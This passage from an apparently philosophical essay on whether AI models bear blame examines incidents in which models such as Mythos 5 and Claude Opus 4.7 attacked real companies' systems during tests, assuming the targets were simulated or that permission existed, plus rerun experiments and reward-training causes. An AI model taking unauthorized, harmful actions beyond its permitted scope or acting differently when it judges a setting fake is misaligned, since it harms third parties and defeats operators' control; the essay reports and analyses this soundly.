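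These failures were also more consistent than the ones Hägele and colleagues measured. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in all four separate runs. The company's name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. The runs shared a prompt, so they were not independent. Still, the case shows that a model can fail in the same way over many hours, which is what Hägele and colleagues would expect if its training had rewarded the wrong thing.

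Someone who thinks ends are internal states would ask whether the models had a bad goal or a false belief. Anthropic tested this by editing the record of a run and letting the model continue from there. When Anthropic strengthened the signs that the system was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of reruns, about as often as before. Its stated belief that the system was a simulation therefore did not decide its actions. It abandoned its original route only when the record included an explicit statement that the system was live.

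Opus 4.7, by contrast, seems to have recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's system from 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. The belief does seem to have mattered in a third model, an internal research system, which stopped every time Anthropic inserted into its reasoning the thought that the target was real. These tests show what the behaviour depended on, but not the states inside the networks. Tools for reading internal activity gave only weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down.

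Butlin's account points to reward training as a source of biased reasoning, because finishing a task is usually rewarded and giving up usually isn't. Anthropic had made some tasks that were impossible to complete properly and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such tasks showed less biased reasoning than the released one, with a median score of 2 against 4 on a scale where 10 is the worst. But Anthropic found no single cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning also did not become more common as reward training went on, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which reward steadily teaches a model to make excuses.

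Bengio and colleagues' account fits less well. The models were pursuing the task people gave them, so an inherited wish to survive isn't needed to explain what they did. Their excuses resemble human ones, and they may have learned that style of reasoning from human text, but the assessment doesn't test this.

Anthropic has responded by training and testing for the behaviour in more situations, as an interpretationist would recommend. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. The newer models took these actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake, so the results are an uncertain guide to what they would do to real systems.

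### Who is responsible

If an end must be one's own, none of these models had ends in the sense that matters for blame. Keshet's conclusion that language models are not fit subjects for praise or blame would then apply to them. The people who built and used them would remain responsible, as the designer of Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's self-driving ambulance does. An owner is likewise responsible for a dog that bites, even though the dog was trying to bite.

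In the incidents, this means looking at what people did. An outside company built the tests, and a configuration error left the internet connection open. Nobody stated in the instructions which systems were off limits. Anthropic ran the models without the filters it uses in its products, as is normal in such tests, and chose the version of Mythos 5 that lacked the tasks about accepting failure. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working.

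Opacity makes it harder to divide this responsibility, because nobody could have told from the weights what the models would do. But people can be at fault if they don't take enough precautions when using something they don't understand. Developers should therefore limit what a system can reach and make sure it can stop.

This view leaves open whether a future system could share the responsibility. Such a system would have to be able to give up an end for a reason. One model, the internal research system, came close when it recognised the name of a real company, declared it outside the exercise and stopped its attack. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of cases. A person who stopped for a reason she understood would probably stop much more reliably.
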